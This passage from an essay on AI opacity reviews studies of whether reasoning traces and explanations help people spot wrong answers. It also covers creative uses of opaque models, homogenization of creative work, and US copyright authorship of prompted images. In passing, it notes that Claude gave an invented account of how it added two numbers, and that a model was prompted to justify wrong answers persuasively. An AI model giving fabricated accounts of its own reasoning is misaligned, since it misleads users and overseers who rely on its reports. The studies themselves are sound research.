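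People who saw a trace accepted right answers about 15 points more often than people who saw only the answer, while both groups accepted wrong answers at practically the same rate. Even the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. The paper's abstract describes traces and after-the-fact explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and claims that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right, which does not match the results for traces.

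Palod and colleagues go further in the introduction, saying that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9 percent with a trace, 43.9 percent with arguments for the answer, and 47.3 percent with the answer alone, the highest of the five. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge can't tell right from wrong when they see only an answer. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations helped.

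The paper's statistical tests compare each condition only with the group that saw arguments on both sides, so none compares a trace with the answer alone. Two of the twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance reached the usual threshold for significance. Compared with the group that saw both sides, people who saw only the answer judged less accurately (p = 0.032), and people who saw only arguments for the answer accepted more of the wrong ones (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for twelve comparisons. With about a hundred right answers and a hundred wrong ones judged in each condition, the apparent benefit of traces could be partly chance.

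The evidence for showing both sides is somewhat better. Participants who saw both accepted 57.3 percent of all answers, the same share as those who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right. The second argument seems to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones without making them more suspicious overall. An example in the paper suggests how this might work. Asked to argue against a correct solution to an integral, the model listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but found none in the solution. When an answer is wrong, the model may be able to name a real mistake. Palod and colleagues did not test whether readers noticed this difference.

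No display made participants good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. The two most accurate groups were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When a problem is well beyond the user's knowledge, reading the model's reasoning is a poor substitute for asking someone who can solve it.

### Why a justification can persuade without informing

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for R1's answers. It was instructed to explain why each answer was correct, even when it wasn't. These arguments could not describe how R1 had reached its answers, yet participants found them the most helpful for understanding this. Participants rated 83.0 percent of the arguments helpful for this purpose, compared with 56.5 percent of the traces R1 wrote while producing its answers.

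Kim and colleagues saw a similar confusion in a smaller study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Many believed that the supporting details in its replies partly showed how it had reached the answer, especially when it listed steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. A fourth shared their view and pointed out that the explanations describe how an ordinary person would reach the answer. The model that added 36 and 59 likewise described the method an ordinary person would use.

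Mistaking a justification for a provenance explanation would be harmless if good justifications came only with right answers. A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if the model would have been less likely to produce one for a wrong answer. Bayes's rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after reading = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

Suppose a model can write a convincing explanation for 90 percent of its right answers and 85 percent of its wrong ones (the figures are invented). A reader who is 50 percent confident that an answer is right should be only about 51 percent confident after reading a convincing explanation. If the model could write one for only 45 percent of its wrong answers, she should be 67 percent confident. The explanation might read the same in both cases and leave her equally sure, because she can't see how often the model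 writes convincing explanations for wrong answers.

Fluent explanations can make wrong outputs harder to catch. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people can find explanations with little content compelling, and that superficial features influence people more when they have little time or knowledge. People also tend to prefer longer, more detailed replies, so training on human judgements rewards explanations that please readers who may not be able to check them.

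Reasoning traces are less polished, which may explain why they informed Palod's participants better than one might expect. Participants accepted 86.7 percent of answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6 percent when they didn't. Their judgements were also more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7 percent, compared with 55.8 percent when they found it helpful). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer. The polished arguments rarely gave that warning, since participants rated only 17 percent of them unhelpful.

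An explanation is much more useful when it gives the reader something to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, draw on two earlier results. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people verify only when the effort is low enough. The self-contradicting explanation about Brazil meets both conditions because it contains two population figures, and anyone can divide one by the other in a few seconds. In terms of the earlier calculation, it makes a check easier and more likely to find the error.

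The same text can therefore help one reader and not another. A mathematics student can test an explanation that uses a symmetry property of integrals, but most other people can't. The results from Palod and colleagues partly fit this. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, those who saw arguments for the answer judged it correctly 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 47.4 percent for those who saw only the answer. On problems they said they couldn't solve, the figures were 51.2 and 46.7 percent. But traces raised accuracy on those problems to 58.9 percent, although the participants presumably couldn't verify the steps. They may have noticed signs of confusion in the text, or the result may be noise in a small subgroup.

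### Which mistakes readers find

Participants in these experiments judged whole answers. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning to see which ones people notice. They used short moral scenarios, each with a picture and a model's step-by-step argument that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. They left an important premise out of some arguments, inserted a contradiction or an invented detail into others, and planted no error in the rest. Each of the 800 participants read one argument, reported whether it contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

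Participants reported an error in 69.0 percent of the arguments with a contradiction, 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, and only 39.4 percent of those with a missing premise. They also reported one in 15.5 percent of the flawless arguments, so even the 39.4 percent includes some lucky guesses. People probably catch fewer errors in everyday use, because chatbots don't ask them whether the reasoning contains a mistake.

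Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they can notice a missing premise only by working out what the argument needs. Some participants may also have filled the gap themselves because they thought the premise too obvious to mention, which wouldn't always mean they were inattentive. But missing premises were the most common flaw when the researchers examined the reasoning of six models on similar scenarios. A language model found them in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the arguments, and human annotators mostly confirmed its judgments.

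People who missed a planted error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 for flawless arguments. People who reported the error averaged 3.30. Finding a flaw may make people trust the verdict less, or people who already dislike a verdict may look harder for flaws in the argument. The data fit either explanation because the researchers did not control who noticed the errors.

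Park and colleagues assigned the tone of the arguments at random. Participants reported errors in 50.4 percent of arguments with hedged wording such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0 percent of those with neutral wording, and 40.5 percent of those with confident wording such as "definitely" and "without doubt". These averages are low enough that they must include the flawless arguments, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. They report that the effect was strongest for missing premises, the errors that readers were already most likely to overlook. Tone made no reliable difference to agreement or trust, so a survey of users' trust would not reveal that confident wording had made them less likely to report errors.

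The layout of the reasoning may also affect whether users catch errors. Lim and colleagues had 50 people compare six formats for reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote about problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic. They inserted a single error into some of the texts and asked participants to find the faulty step.

| Format | Preferred overall by | False alarms | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
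| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several lines of reasoning | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors, and plain steps were the best. Lim and colleagues conclude that what people prefer diverges sharply from what helps them verify, but the two formats differed in popularity by only two votes out of 50. Each participant looked for errors in each format only once, so the two error rates in each row are together based on at most 50 judgements. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent would match two people out of 26 and five out of 24.

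Participants also had some idea of what worked. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, they chose plain steps most often. For locating an error, they most often chose the series of smaller problems, which came a close second in the test. The results suggest that extra structure doesn't reliably help people find mistakes, and that developers shouldn't choose a format by popularity alone. The experiment also provides little evidence about when people accept wrong answers, because its errors were planted in originally correct solutions.

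### Safeguards that don't depend on an explanation

If people skim explanations, a designer can make them think before they rely on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and called it cognitive forcing. One version asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's, and another made them wait for the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that competes on convenience has little reason to adopt them.

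Answering first is especially useful with an opaque system, because the user can compare the output with her own answer. If the two differ, she knows there is a question to settle. A tenant who writes down what she thinks her lease says about the deposit before asking a chatbot will notice a disagreement that she might have missed had she read its answer first. But this works only if she has an informed view. Most of Palod's participants would have had to guess at the exam problems, so a difference between their answer and the output would have been little evidence that the output was wrong.

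A pause gives people time to check an output, but it doesn't give them a better way to check it or a reason to do so. The money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment gave people such a reason.

A safeguard can also reduce acceptance of wrong answers by making people more suspicious of all outputs, including correct ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested several interventions for people who receive advice from language models. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the interventions reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. Such a result can look like success if a study reports only how often people accept wrong answers.

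To see what such a result can mean, suppose that users of a chatbot accept 80 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. The developer adds a warning that any answer may be mistaken, and both rates fall by 15 points, to 65 and 45 percent (all of these figures are invented). Users now accept a quarter fewer of the wrong answers, but they are no better at telling which ones are wrong. On questions with two possible answers, the formula from Kim's experiment gives:

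| Share of the chatbot's answers that are right | Users' score without the warning | Users' score with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 76% | 64% |

When the chatbot is 50 percent accurate, the warning doesn't change users' accuracy on average. When it is 90 percent accurate, the warning lowers users' accuracy by 12 points, because it makes them reject many more right answers than wrong ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose, but on a quiz question it would just make people do worse. Many experiments use a chatbot that is wrong half the time, because frequent errors are easier to study. These experiments understate the harm a general warning would do with a more accurate chatbot.

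Another possible safeguard is a second AI that checks the first. Park and colleagues gave their planted errors to six models and found much the same pattern as with people. Depending on the model, the AI detected 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions but only 30 to 68 percent of the missing premises. When the researchers ran the test five times on each argument in a smaller set, the checker caught every contradiction in every run, but it noticed fewer than half of the missing premises across all five runs combined.

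The wording of the request made a large difference. A model found 31 percent of the missing premises when asked a generic question. When given a description of the possible kinds of error, it found 79 percent but raised false alarms on 20 percent of the flawless arguments. When asked specifically about omissions, it found 90 percent but reported problems in half of the flawless arguments. A user can likewise ask a chatbot what an argument leaves out, but should treat the reply as a list of things to look into, since some of the gaps it names may not matter.

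Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for readers. This seems promising, because models are good at finding contradictions and anyone can confirm a highlighted one by comparing two sentences. Nobody has yet shown that highlighting helps in everyday use, and readers might come to treat text without highlights as verified. A consistent explanation of a wrong answer would have no highlights, and participants accepted such explanations 83.3 percent of the time.

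### Deciding and creating

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

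This loss would be expected if people can't tell which answers are wrong. When the AI is right more often than they are, their corrections remove more right answers than errors. Later work with language models shows that changing how answers are displayed can help a little. When answers came with links alone, Kim's participants did slightly better than the chatbot, but the same pattern of accepting and rejecting answers would have left them far behind a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time. As models improve, they will be right more often than their users on more tasks, and occasional checks by someone who can verify the answer may do more good than asking every user to question every output.

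Vaccaro and her co-authors also found that the losses were in experiments where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating content had significantly better results. Only a small minority of the experiments involved creation, so this is less certain than the overall finding. A plausible reason for the difference is that someone deciding whether to believe an answer can mostly only accept or reject it, and often can't tell which is right. But if a chatbot suggests "Time is a river" for a eulogy, the writer can keep the line, change the image or cut it, and judge for herself whether the result is good.

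## Opacity in creative practice

A metaphor, a picture or a tune succeeds or fails largely through qualities that people can see or hear, so its maker can check them in seconds without knowing how the model produced it. Someone writing a eulogy can read "Time is a river" aloud and hear whether it suits the person she is mourning. A traveller who asks about refunds can't tell from the wording of the answer whether it is true, because that depends on the fare rules.

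A bad image does less harm than a bad answer about a drug dose, because an illustrator can throw it away and ask again. Unexpected results, which nobody wants in an answer about a dose, may also improve her work. If she requests a calm sea and gets water that looks like folded cloth, she may prefer it to what she had in mind.

However, the illustrator can't tell by looking at the picture whether it follows another artist's work closely enough to raise copyright questions, or whether hundreds of other people have received nearly the same sea.

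### Art that uses unexplained behaviour

Some artists go beyond accepting opacity and make it part of their work. *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues, 2024) examines nine artworks that generate or classify images. It starts from a 2003 paper in which Gaver and colleagues treated ambiguity as a resource for designers, because an object open to several interpretations invites people to work out a meaning for themselves.

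| Work | What the artists did | What viewers have to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| *The Butcher's Son*, Mario Klingemann | Enlarged low-resolution skin and hair into a full portrait and kept the resulting flaws | A painterly body that doesn't quite fit together |
| *Learning to See*, Memo Akten | Gave live video of chargers, pens and fabric to models trained on waves, flowers and fire | Household objects that turn into sea, petals or flames |
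| *Poison*, shown at the MUNCH museum | Used a version of the model from early in its training | Munch's "Green Room" as a space that never comes into focus |
| *Unsupervised*, Refik Anadol | Trained a model on 138,151 images from the Museum of Modern Art's archive | Moving colours and shapes in which no single artwork is recognisable |
| *POSTcard Landscapes from Lanzarote*, Varvara & Mar | Trained one model on tourists' views of the island and another on local views | Shapes that vaguely resemble landscapes or aeroplanes |
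| *Machine Bias*, Nushin Isabelle Yazdani | Generated faces of "future" prisoners from photographs of US inmates | Whether a face could ever predict a crime |
| *ImageNet Roulette*, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen | Let people upload photographs and see the labels a model gave them | Why the model labels Hillary Clinton a flutist |
| *Biometric Mirror*, Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces | Rated visitors' faces for traits such as aggressiveness and weirdness | What such a rating could mean |
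| *in transitu*, Ada Ada Ada | Ran photographs of herself through five gender-recognition models | Why models disagree about one photograph, each with near-total confidence |

The artists chose a half-trained model for *Poison* because its blurred, shifting pictures suited paintings that are themselves ambiguous. Engineers would regard that model as a failure. *Learning to See* likewise depends on giving models the wrong kind of input.

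Sivertsen and colleagues draw on these works to argue that designers should consider leaving some AI unexplained. They suggest that explanations might strengthen people's belief in a system's ability to decide, while an enigmatic system might prompt them to interpret and question it. The first claim fits the experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The second is conjecture, because they analysed the works and the artists' statements but did not study viewers. An enigmatic system also suits a gallery better than a tenancy dispute, where a tenant still needs to find out whether she can recover her deposit.

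The nine works are also better explained than this argument implies. Sivertsen and colleagues included only works whose makers had published a technical description, and they found none that pointed something out without explaining why. A viewer who didn't know about the prison photographs would see *Machine Bias* as a set of ordinary-looking faces. The artists disclosed the data and the method but left the model's internal steps obscure, so their practice supports accepting opacity but not secrecy.

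### Learning a model by handling it

An artist who likes an accidental result may want to make more work like it. Tecks, Peschlow and Vigliensoni (2024), in *Explainability Paths for Sustained Artistic Practice with AI*, argue that popular music generators are poorly suited to this. A text prompt gives a musician little control over details or over how a whole piece holds together. They also doubt that training on an enormous collection, such as the 1.2 million songs behind the music generator Jukebox, helps someone who wants to develop a body of work, though it may produce surprising mixtures of genres.

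An artist can have this kind of control without a full explanation of how the generator works. An image generator running on her own computer will normally return the same picture if she keeps the same model, prompt, settings and seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). The process is repeatable, though still opaque. To vary the picture on purpose, she also needs to know how her changes affect it.

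In *Explainability-in-Action*, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025) offer a way to learn this through model bending, their term for altering a diffusion model from the inside. The name comes from circuit bending, in which musicians rewire toys and synthesizers to get strange sounds. Their tool is an add-on for ComfyUI, an open-source program that displays an image generator as connected boxes. One box loads the model, another converts the prompt into numbers, a third removes noise step by step, and a fourth turns the result into a picture. The add-on inserts a box that modifies the model before the noise removal starts.

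The usual target is the network that estimates the noise, called a UNet. Its first blocks of layers shrink the image data, its middle blocks process the small version, and its last blocks expand it again. The artist clicks on a layer in a diagram of the network and chooses an operation, such as rotating the layer's output, multiplying it by a number or adding noise to it. If the layer would normally pass on h, it now passes on

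h′ = B(h)

where B is the chosen operation. The weights stay the same and the model needs no new training. But the network runs at every step of noise removal, so a picture made in 20 steps undergoes the alteration 20 times. Each altered estimate changes the picture from which the next step starts, which makes the final effect hard to predict without trying it.

Abuzuraiq and Pasquier's example uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "analog style portrait of a person", seed 42 and 20 steps. They rotate the output of selected layers and show the results beside the unaltered portrait. They keep everything else constant, so any difference comes from the rotation. Anthropic's researchers used the same logic when they replaced "Texas" features with "California" features inside Claude. However, they were testing a hypothesis about what those features represented, while an artist can begin without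 one.

Suppose that rotating one layer tilts the sitter's head and rotating another roughens the skin. The artist repeats both rotations with other prompts and seeds, because an effect seen once may be specific to that portrait. If the tilt keeps appearing, she can use it deliberately. She has learned what rotating that layer does, but not why it has this effect or why the sitter has that face.

Abuzuraiq and Pasquier accept this limit. They value explanation insofar as it helps artists get the results they want, and don't think it has to explain everything about how the model works. They also expect artists to need some theory, such as what each component is for. Their paper demonstrates the tool without testing it with artists, so its claim that bending builds intuition is plausible but unproven. The knowledge may also be short-lived. They worry that websites offering thousands of ready-made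 models encourage people to keep switching instead of getting to know one well.

Musicians can gain familiarity with a model earlier in the process by choosing its training material. Tecks and colleagues sorted about 35 hours of archive recordings from a human rights museum in Santiago, Chile, into public recordings, music and home recordings. They trained a separate model on each with RAVE, a system that compresses sound into a few numbers and reconstructs sound from them. They used eight numbers and linked them to a performer's facial movements, so that changing expression changed the sound. Because training runs were short, they could revise the selection of recordings and try again.

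*Embodied Exploration of Latent Spaces and Explainable AI* (Wilson, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-hour performance in Berlin that used a RAVE model trained on the performers' own voices. Sensors in fabric on the performers' faces controlled the artificial voice. Performers repeated movements to find out what the model would do, and often wanted to connect a sound with a movement, especially when words became intelligible. Because the model includes some randomness, they could learn its tendencies but not predict every sound.

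Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns (2026), in *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency*, compare this kind of learning to a craftsperson's knowledge of wood or textiles. They propose "material explainability", meaning tools, tutorials and shared examples that let artists work with a model directly. Their toolkit spreads a sound model's internal values over a two-dimensional surface, so a musician can move a stylus across it and hear the result.

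They report reflections from four artists who used it. Jiatong Liu described learning to handle unpredictability through trial and error "without fully eliminating uncertainty". Nico García-Peguinho found this kind of sound synthesis less intuitive than the conventional kind and said that users often have to build their own tools. All four were already interested in the technology, so their reflections can't show how well the approach would suit other musicians. But Liu's remark suggests that wanting surprise is compatible with wanting control, since an artist can learn roughly where to expect surprises.

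### What a glitch explains

Several of these researchers belong to the XAIxArts (explainable AI for the arts) community. In *XAIxArts Manifesto*, Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) set out the community's aims, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with 39 researchers and creative practitioners. They complain that most work on explaining AI serves productivity and efficiency. Their four themes are empowerment, inclusion and fairness; the value of artistic practice; hacking and glitches; and openness. Among other things, they call for consent from people whose data trains a model, residencies for artists in AI laboratories, and regular checks that tools are accessible.

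They share Sivertsen and colleagues' liking for errors but want to use them differently, to reveal a model's inner workings and limits through play instead of technical explanation. This can work for the limits but not for the inner workings. A portrait with six fingers on one hand shows that the model doesn't reliably get hands right. An artist who provokes many such errors can find out when they happen, but she still won't know what in the network causes them. The manifesto is a call to action and doesn't test whether audiences understand AI better after seeing its mistakes.

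### Artists who cannot rely on sight

The case for accepting opacity in art assumes that the maker can inspect the result. Raman and Brady (2024), in *Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists*, interviewed six artists for whom this is difficult or impossible. One, a potter, is totally blind. The other five are legally blind and may have some useful sight. None had used the image generator Midjourney before. They dictated prompts to a sighted researcher, who generated the images and described them on request.

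The potter asked for a hand-shaped mask with rings on the fingers whose braille letters spelled "dream", but the image did not contain that braille. Another artist requested a guide dog and its handler walking among the stars, and got an ordinary dog with the wrong kind of leash. A sighted person who knew nothing about braille or guide dogs might have approved both pictures. The artists knew what the pictures should show but needed someone else to look at them.

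The artists wanted to know how their prompts had produced the images, what pictures the model had learned from, and why the results differed from their own work even when they described pieces they had made. Raman and Brady conclude that artists need explanations that link prompts to images and show the tool's apparent artistic choices.

A description of the picture would tell the potter what it shows, but not why the model drew it that way. He can still reject the image if he learns that the marks on the rings aren't braille. Raman and Brady suggest software that describes a scene and answers questions about it, so that an artist can revise the prompt. But that software would also be opaque, and if it misidentified the marks as braille, he might never find out. He would do better to ask a person who reads braille, at least about details that matter.

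An explanation of the process would help him more with the next attempt, because he could find out whether to change the prompt or give up on braille with this model. But a tool's fluent account of its artistic reasons might be invented, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 was. Trying several prompts and getting a reliable description of each image would be a safer way to learn. The findings are preliminary and come from only a few interviews, but they show that opacity is a bigger problem when a maker can't easily judge the output.

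### When many people accept the same suggestion

A sighted artist can give up judgement too, by taking the first picture that looks good enough. No fact shows that she was wrong, so the experiments on overreliance reveal little about her choice, but she has still let the system determine what the picture will be. This may be sensible for a party invitation. The loss is hard to see in any single work, but it shows up when researchers compare the work of many people.

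In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Of those offered ideas, 88.4 percent requested at least one. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

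Stories in the one-idea group scored 5.4 percent higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and 3.7 percent higher for usefulness, which here meant suitability for readers and publishers. In the five-idea group, the gains were 8.1 and 9.0 percent. Writers who did poorly on a separate creativity test gained most, and those who did well gained little.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each one into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how close it was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one AI idea and by 0.72 when they had access to up to five. These shifts are small, at 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the range among stories written without AI. Writers also stayed closer to the AI's idea than chance would explain, although they were free to ignore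 it.

Whether a person takes an idea from the AI or only asks it to improve the wording seems to matter a good deal. In the preprint *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received a metaphor and its explanation from an AI, and some wrote their own metaphor and used AI only for the explanation. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the rest of its pool.

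| How people worked | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| With metaphors from AI | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| With AI help on their own metaphors | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that metaphors from AI made both groups' work more alike, while help with people's own metaphors made no reliable difference. But when they measured the metaphors together with their explanations, both kinds of help increased similarity. Writers who got help with their own metaphors had kept their ideas but begun to express them in a common style. A separate panel rated writers who received AI ideas as more creative, so individuals have a reason to use these ideas even though they make writers' work more alike.

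Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for what happens as more people use the same AI. Diversity is the average difference between two works drawn at random. If a share x of people use the AI, it equals

(1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Suppose two works differ by 0.6 on average if at least one was made without AI, and by 0.3 if both were made with it (these figures are invented). Diversity, the average difference across all pairs of works, is then 0.6 if nobody uses AI, 0.525 if half of creators do, and 0.3 if everyone does. The second half of creators to adopt AI reduces diversity three times as much as the first half, because pairs in which both works were made with AI are rare at first. Early users therefore have little reason to notice a problem.

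To estimate the real values, Nguyen and colleagues collected 1,600 short stories and imaginative hypotheses. One task was to explain why the stars might be vanishing one by one. People's answers included an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy, while three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter. Diversity fell most steeply when the final work was the AI's own output. The researchers generated this output directly, without any participants choosing to copy it, so the result shows the effect of everyone copying but doesn't measure how many people do.

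Works that people made with the AI were more diverse than the AI's own but less diverse than people's unaided work. Quality was higher when people wrote a draft for the AI to finish than when they edited the AI's draft, but writing the draft took about as long as working alone. People who keep more of the judgement therefore seem to lose much of the time the AI would save them.

Replies can score as similar just because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas still passed the similarity threshold used in *Artificial Hivemind*. *Artificial Hivemind* also had no human answers for comparison. The three experiments above included them, so their evidence of convergence is stronger, though it comes from short exercises and not from novels or years of an artist's work.

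Users can reduce the sameness to some extent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' replies more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompting can make individual ideas more novel, but that ideas from different models remain very similar. Raising the temperature also has limits. When Dong and Yakura set GPT-4o mini to a temperature of 2.0, 14.3 percent of its words were gibberish.

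The eulogy writer might keep her river image even though the chatbot will probably suggest one to other people who ask, since mourners want comfort more than novelty. If she wants an image that belongs to the person who died, she can write one from memory before she opens the chatbot, then reject any suggested wording that doesn't sound like her.

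## Authorship and credit when the maker cannot predict the output

A eulogy writer who supplies her own image and rejects wording that doesn't sound like her can fairly call the eulogy hers. Someone who describes a picture to an image generator and publishes what it returns has a weaker claim. She chose the subject and approved the result, but could not have said beforehand what it would look like.

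In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone do not make a user the author of an output, given the technology then generally available.

### The argument from control

The Office's reasoning has five steps:

1. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, and only a human being can be an author.
2. The author is the person who turns the idea into a particular expression. Someone who has another party do this is the author only if that party's work is mechanical.
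3. A prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines most of the expression.
4. The same prompt can produce quite different outputs, which is further evidence that the user doesn't control the expression.
5. A prompt alone therefore doesn't make the user an author.

The second step comes from authorship disputes between people. In one, a man gave a printer a set of maps and exact directions for combining them. The court treated him as the author because the printer had not changed the substance of his work. In another, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do, and the court held that she was not an author of the program. The Office thinks prompting is more like the second case.

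To illustrate the third step, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also included more than a dozen terms for weather, lighting and camera style. The picture had the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" listed in the prompt. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, so Gemini filled these in. It also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

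A user could add "no human hand" to the prompt and try again. The US Copyright Office compares this to rolling the dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one. The effort of revising prompts doesn't make the user an author either, since US copyright protects original expression, not hard work.

The dice comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because a user who adds "Siamese" to the prompt and gets a Siamese cat has changed the odds. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a user should count as the author when the instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception. The Office answers that even highly detailed prompts don't currently control how the system carries them out. This answer is fair in the cat example, but it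 makes authorship a matter of degree, and the Office leaves how much of the expression a person must determine to case-by-case judgement. It accepts that future systems may give users enough control.

### Whether the black box matters

The U.S. Copyright Office uses the phrase "black box" when it describes the technology and summarises public comments, but only once in its own analysis, where it attributes the variation in the pictures to the black box's interpretations of the user's directions. A reader might conclude that the user isn't an author because nobody understands the system.

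The argument doesn't need that premise. If researchers traced the human hand to features in Gemini's network and explained them to the user, she would understand the picture better, but she still wouldn't have chosen the hand. If a generator nobody understood always reproduced every line and colour its user specified, its contribution would be mechanical, and the second step would no longer count against her.

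The Office's registrations support this reading. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt asking for a realistic image of a cyborg woman. The Office registered Kashtanova's authorship of the parts of the drawing that remained visible, such as the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves, but excluded the realistic lips and the shadows, which the system added. Kashtanova had no special insight into the network but controlled part of the picture by drawing it.

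A patron who perfectly understands what a painter did is still not the author of the painting. However, one sentence in the Office's analysis suggests that understanding matters to authorship. There the Office notes that a person who hires an artist, unlike a person who prompts a machine, can "oversee, direct, and understand" the artist's contributions. Understanding helps indirectly, by making control possible, as when an artist learns which layer of a network to rotate to tilt a sitter's head.

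In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a photograph had no author because a machine made it. The Court pointed to the photographer's choices of pose, costume and light, and did not require him to understand optics. The US Copyright Office doesn't object to chance either. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land, but he chose the colours and the number of layers and made each movement himself. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running chooses the angle and exposure, though not when an animal walks past.

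The fourth step of the argument is therefore only evidence for the third. If the user fixed the seed, then after the first run she could predict how the cat would look, but its pose would be no more her choice than before.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position in court. Brooks (2026) recounts in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* that Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Allen says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each prompt returned four images, or about 2,500 in total. He picked one, had Midjourney generate four variations of it, and chose one of those. He then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it.

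The U.S. Copyright Office answered Allen's arguments in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026). Allen argues that his prompts covered the scene, tone, colours, composition and period style, so the image reflects his conception. He cites *Sarony* to show that using a machine doesn't prevent authorship, and photography cases to show that luck doesn't either. He also argues that artists may adopt accidents as their own, relying on a 1951 decision about engravings. The judges in that case remarked that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, he could claim copyright in the resulting variation.

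Allen's comparison with a camera has some force. Someone who photographs a street with a phone is normally the author of the photograph, even though the phone sets the focus and she didn't arrange the scene. Allen surely gave his picture more thought, but she determines exactly how the scene is framed by deciding where to stand and when to press the button. Her copyright is also narrow. In one case that both sides discuss, a photographer could not claim copyright in a father's pose with his daughter on his back, their clothes or the church behind them. Allen's prompts may have influenced far more of his picture, but they determined its details much less exactly.

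The U.S. Copyright Office relies heavily on Midjourney's instructions to users. Midjourney discourages long lists of details and warns that anything left out "will be randomized" and that asking for a party with no cake will probably produce a cake. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears gave four different bunnies, several with high ears. Allen did not claim to have specified how many people appear in his image, what they wear or where the light comes from. The Office answers the thunderclap example by saying that a startled engraver still makes the mark himself, whereas Allen wants to adopt expression that came from Midjourney.

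It also finds no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. But they may well have affected Allen, who could have learned from looking at 2,500 pictures which words reliably produced the composition he wanted. That would be a form of control. Nobody can assess whether he had it, because he refused to disclose his prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

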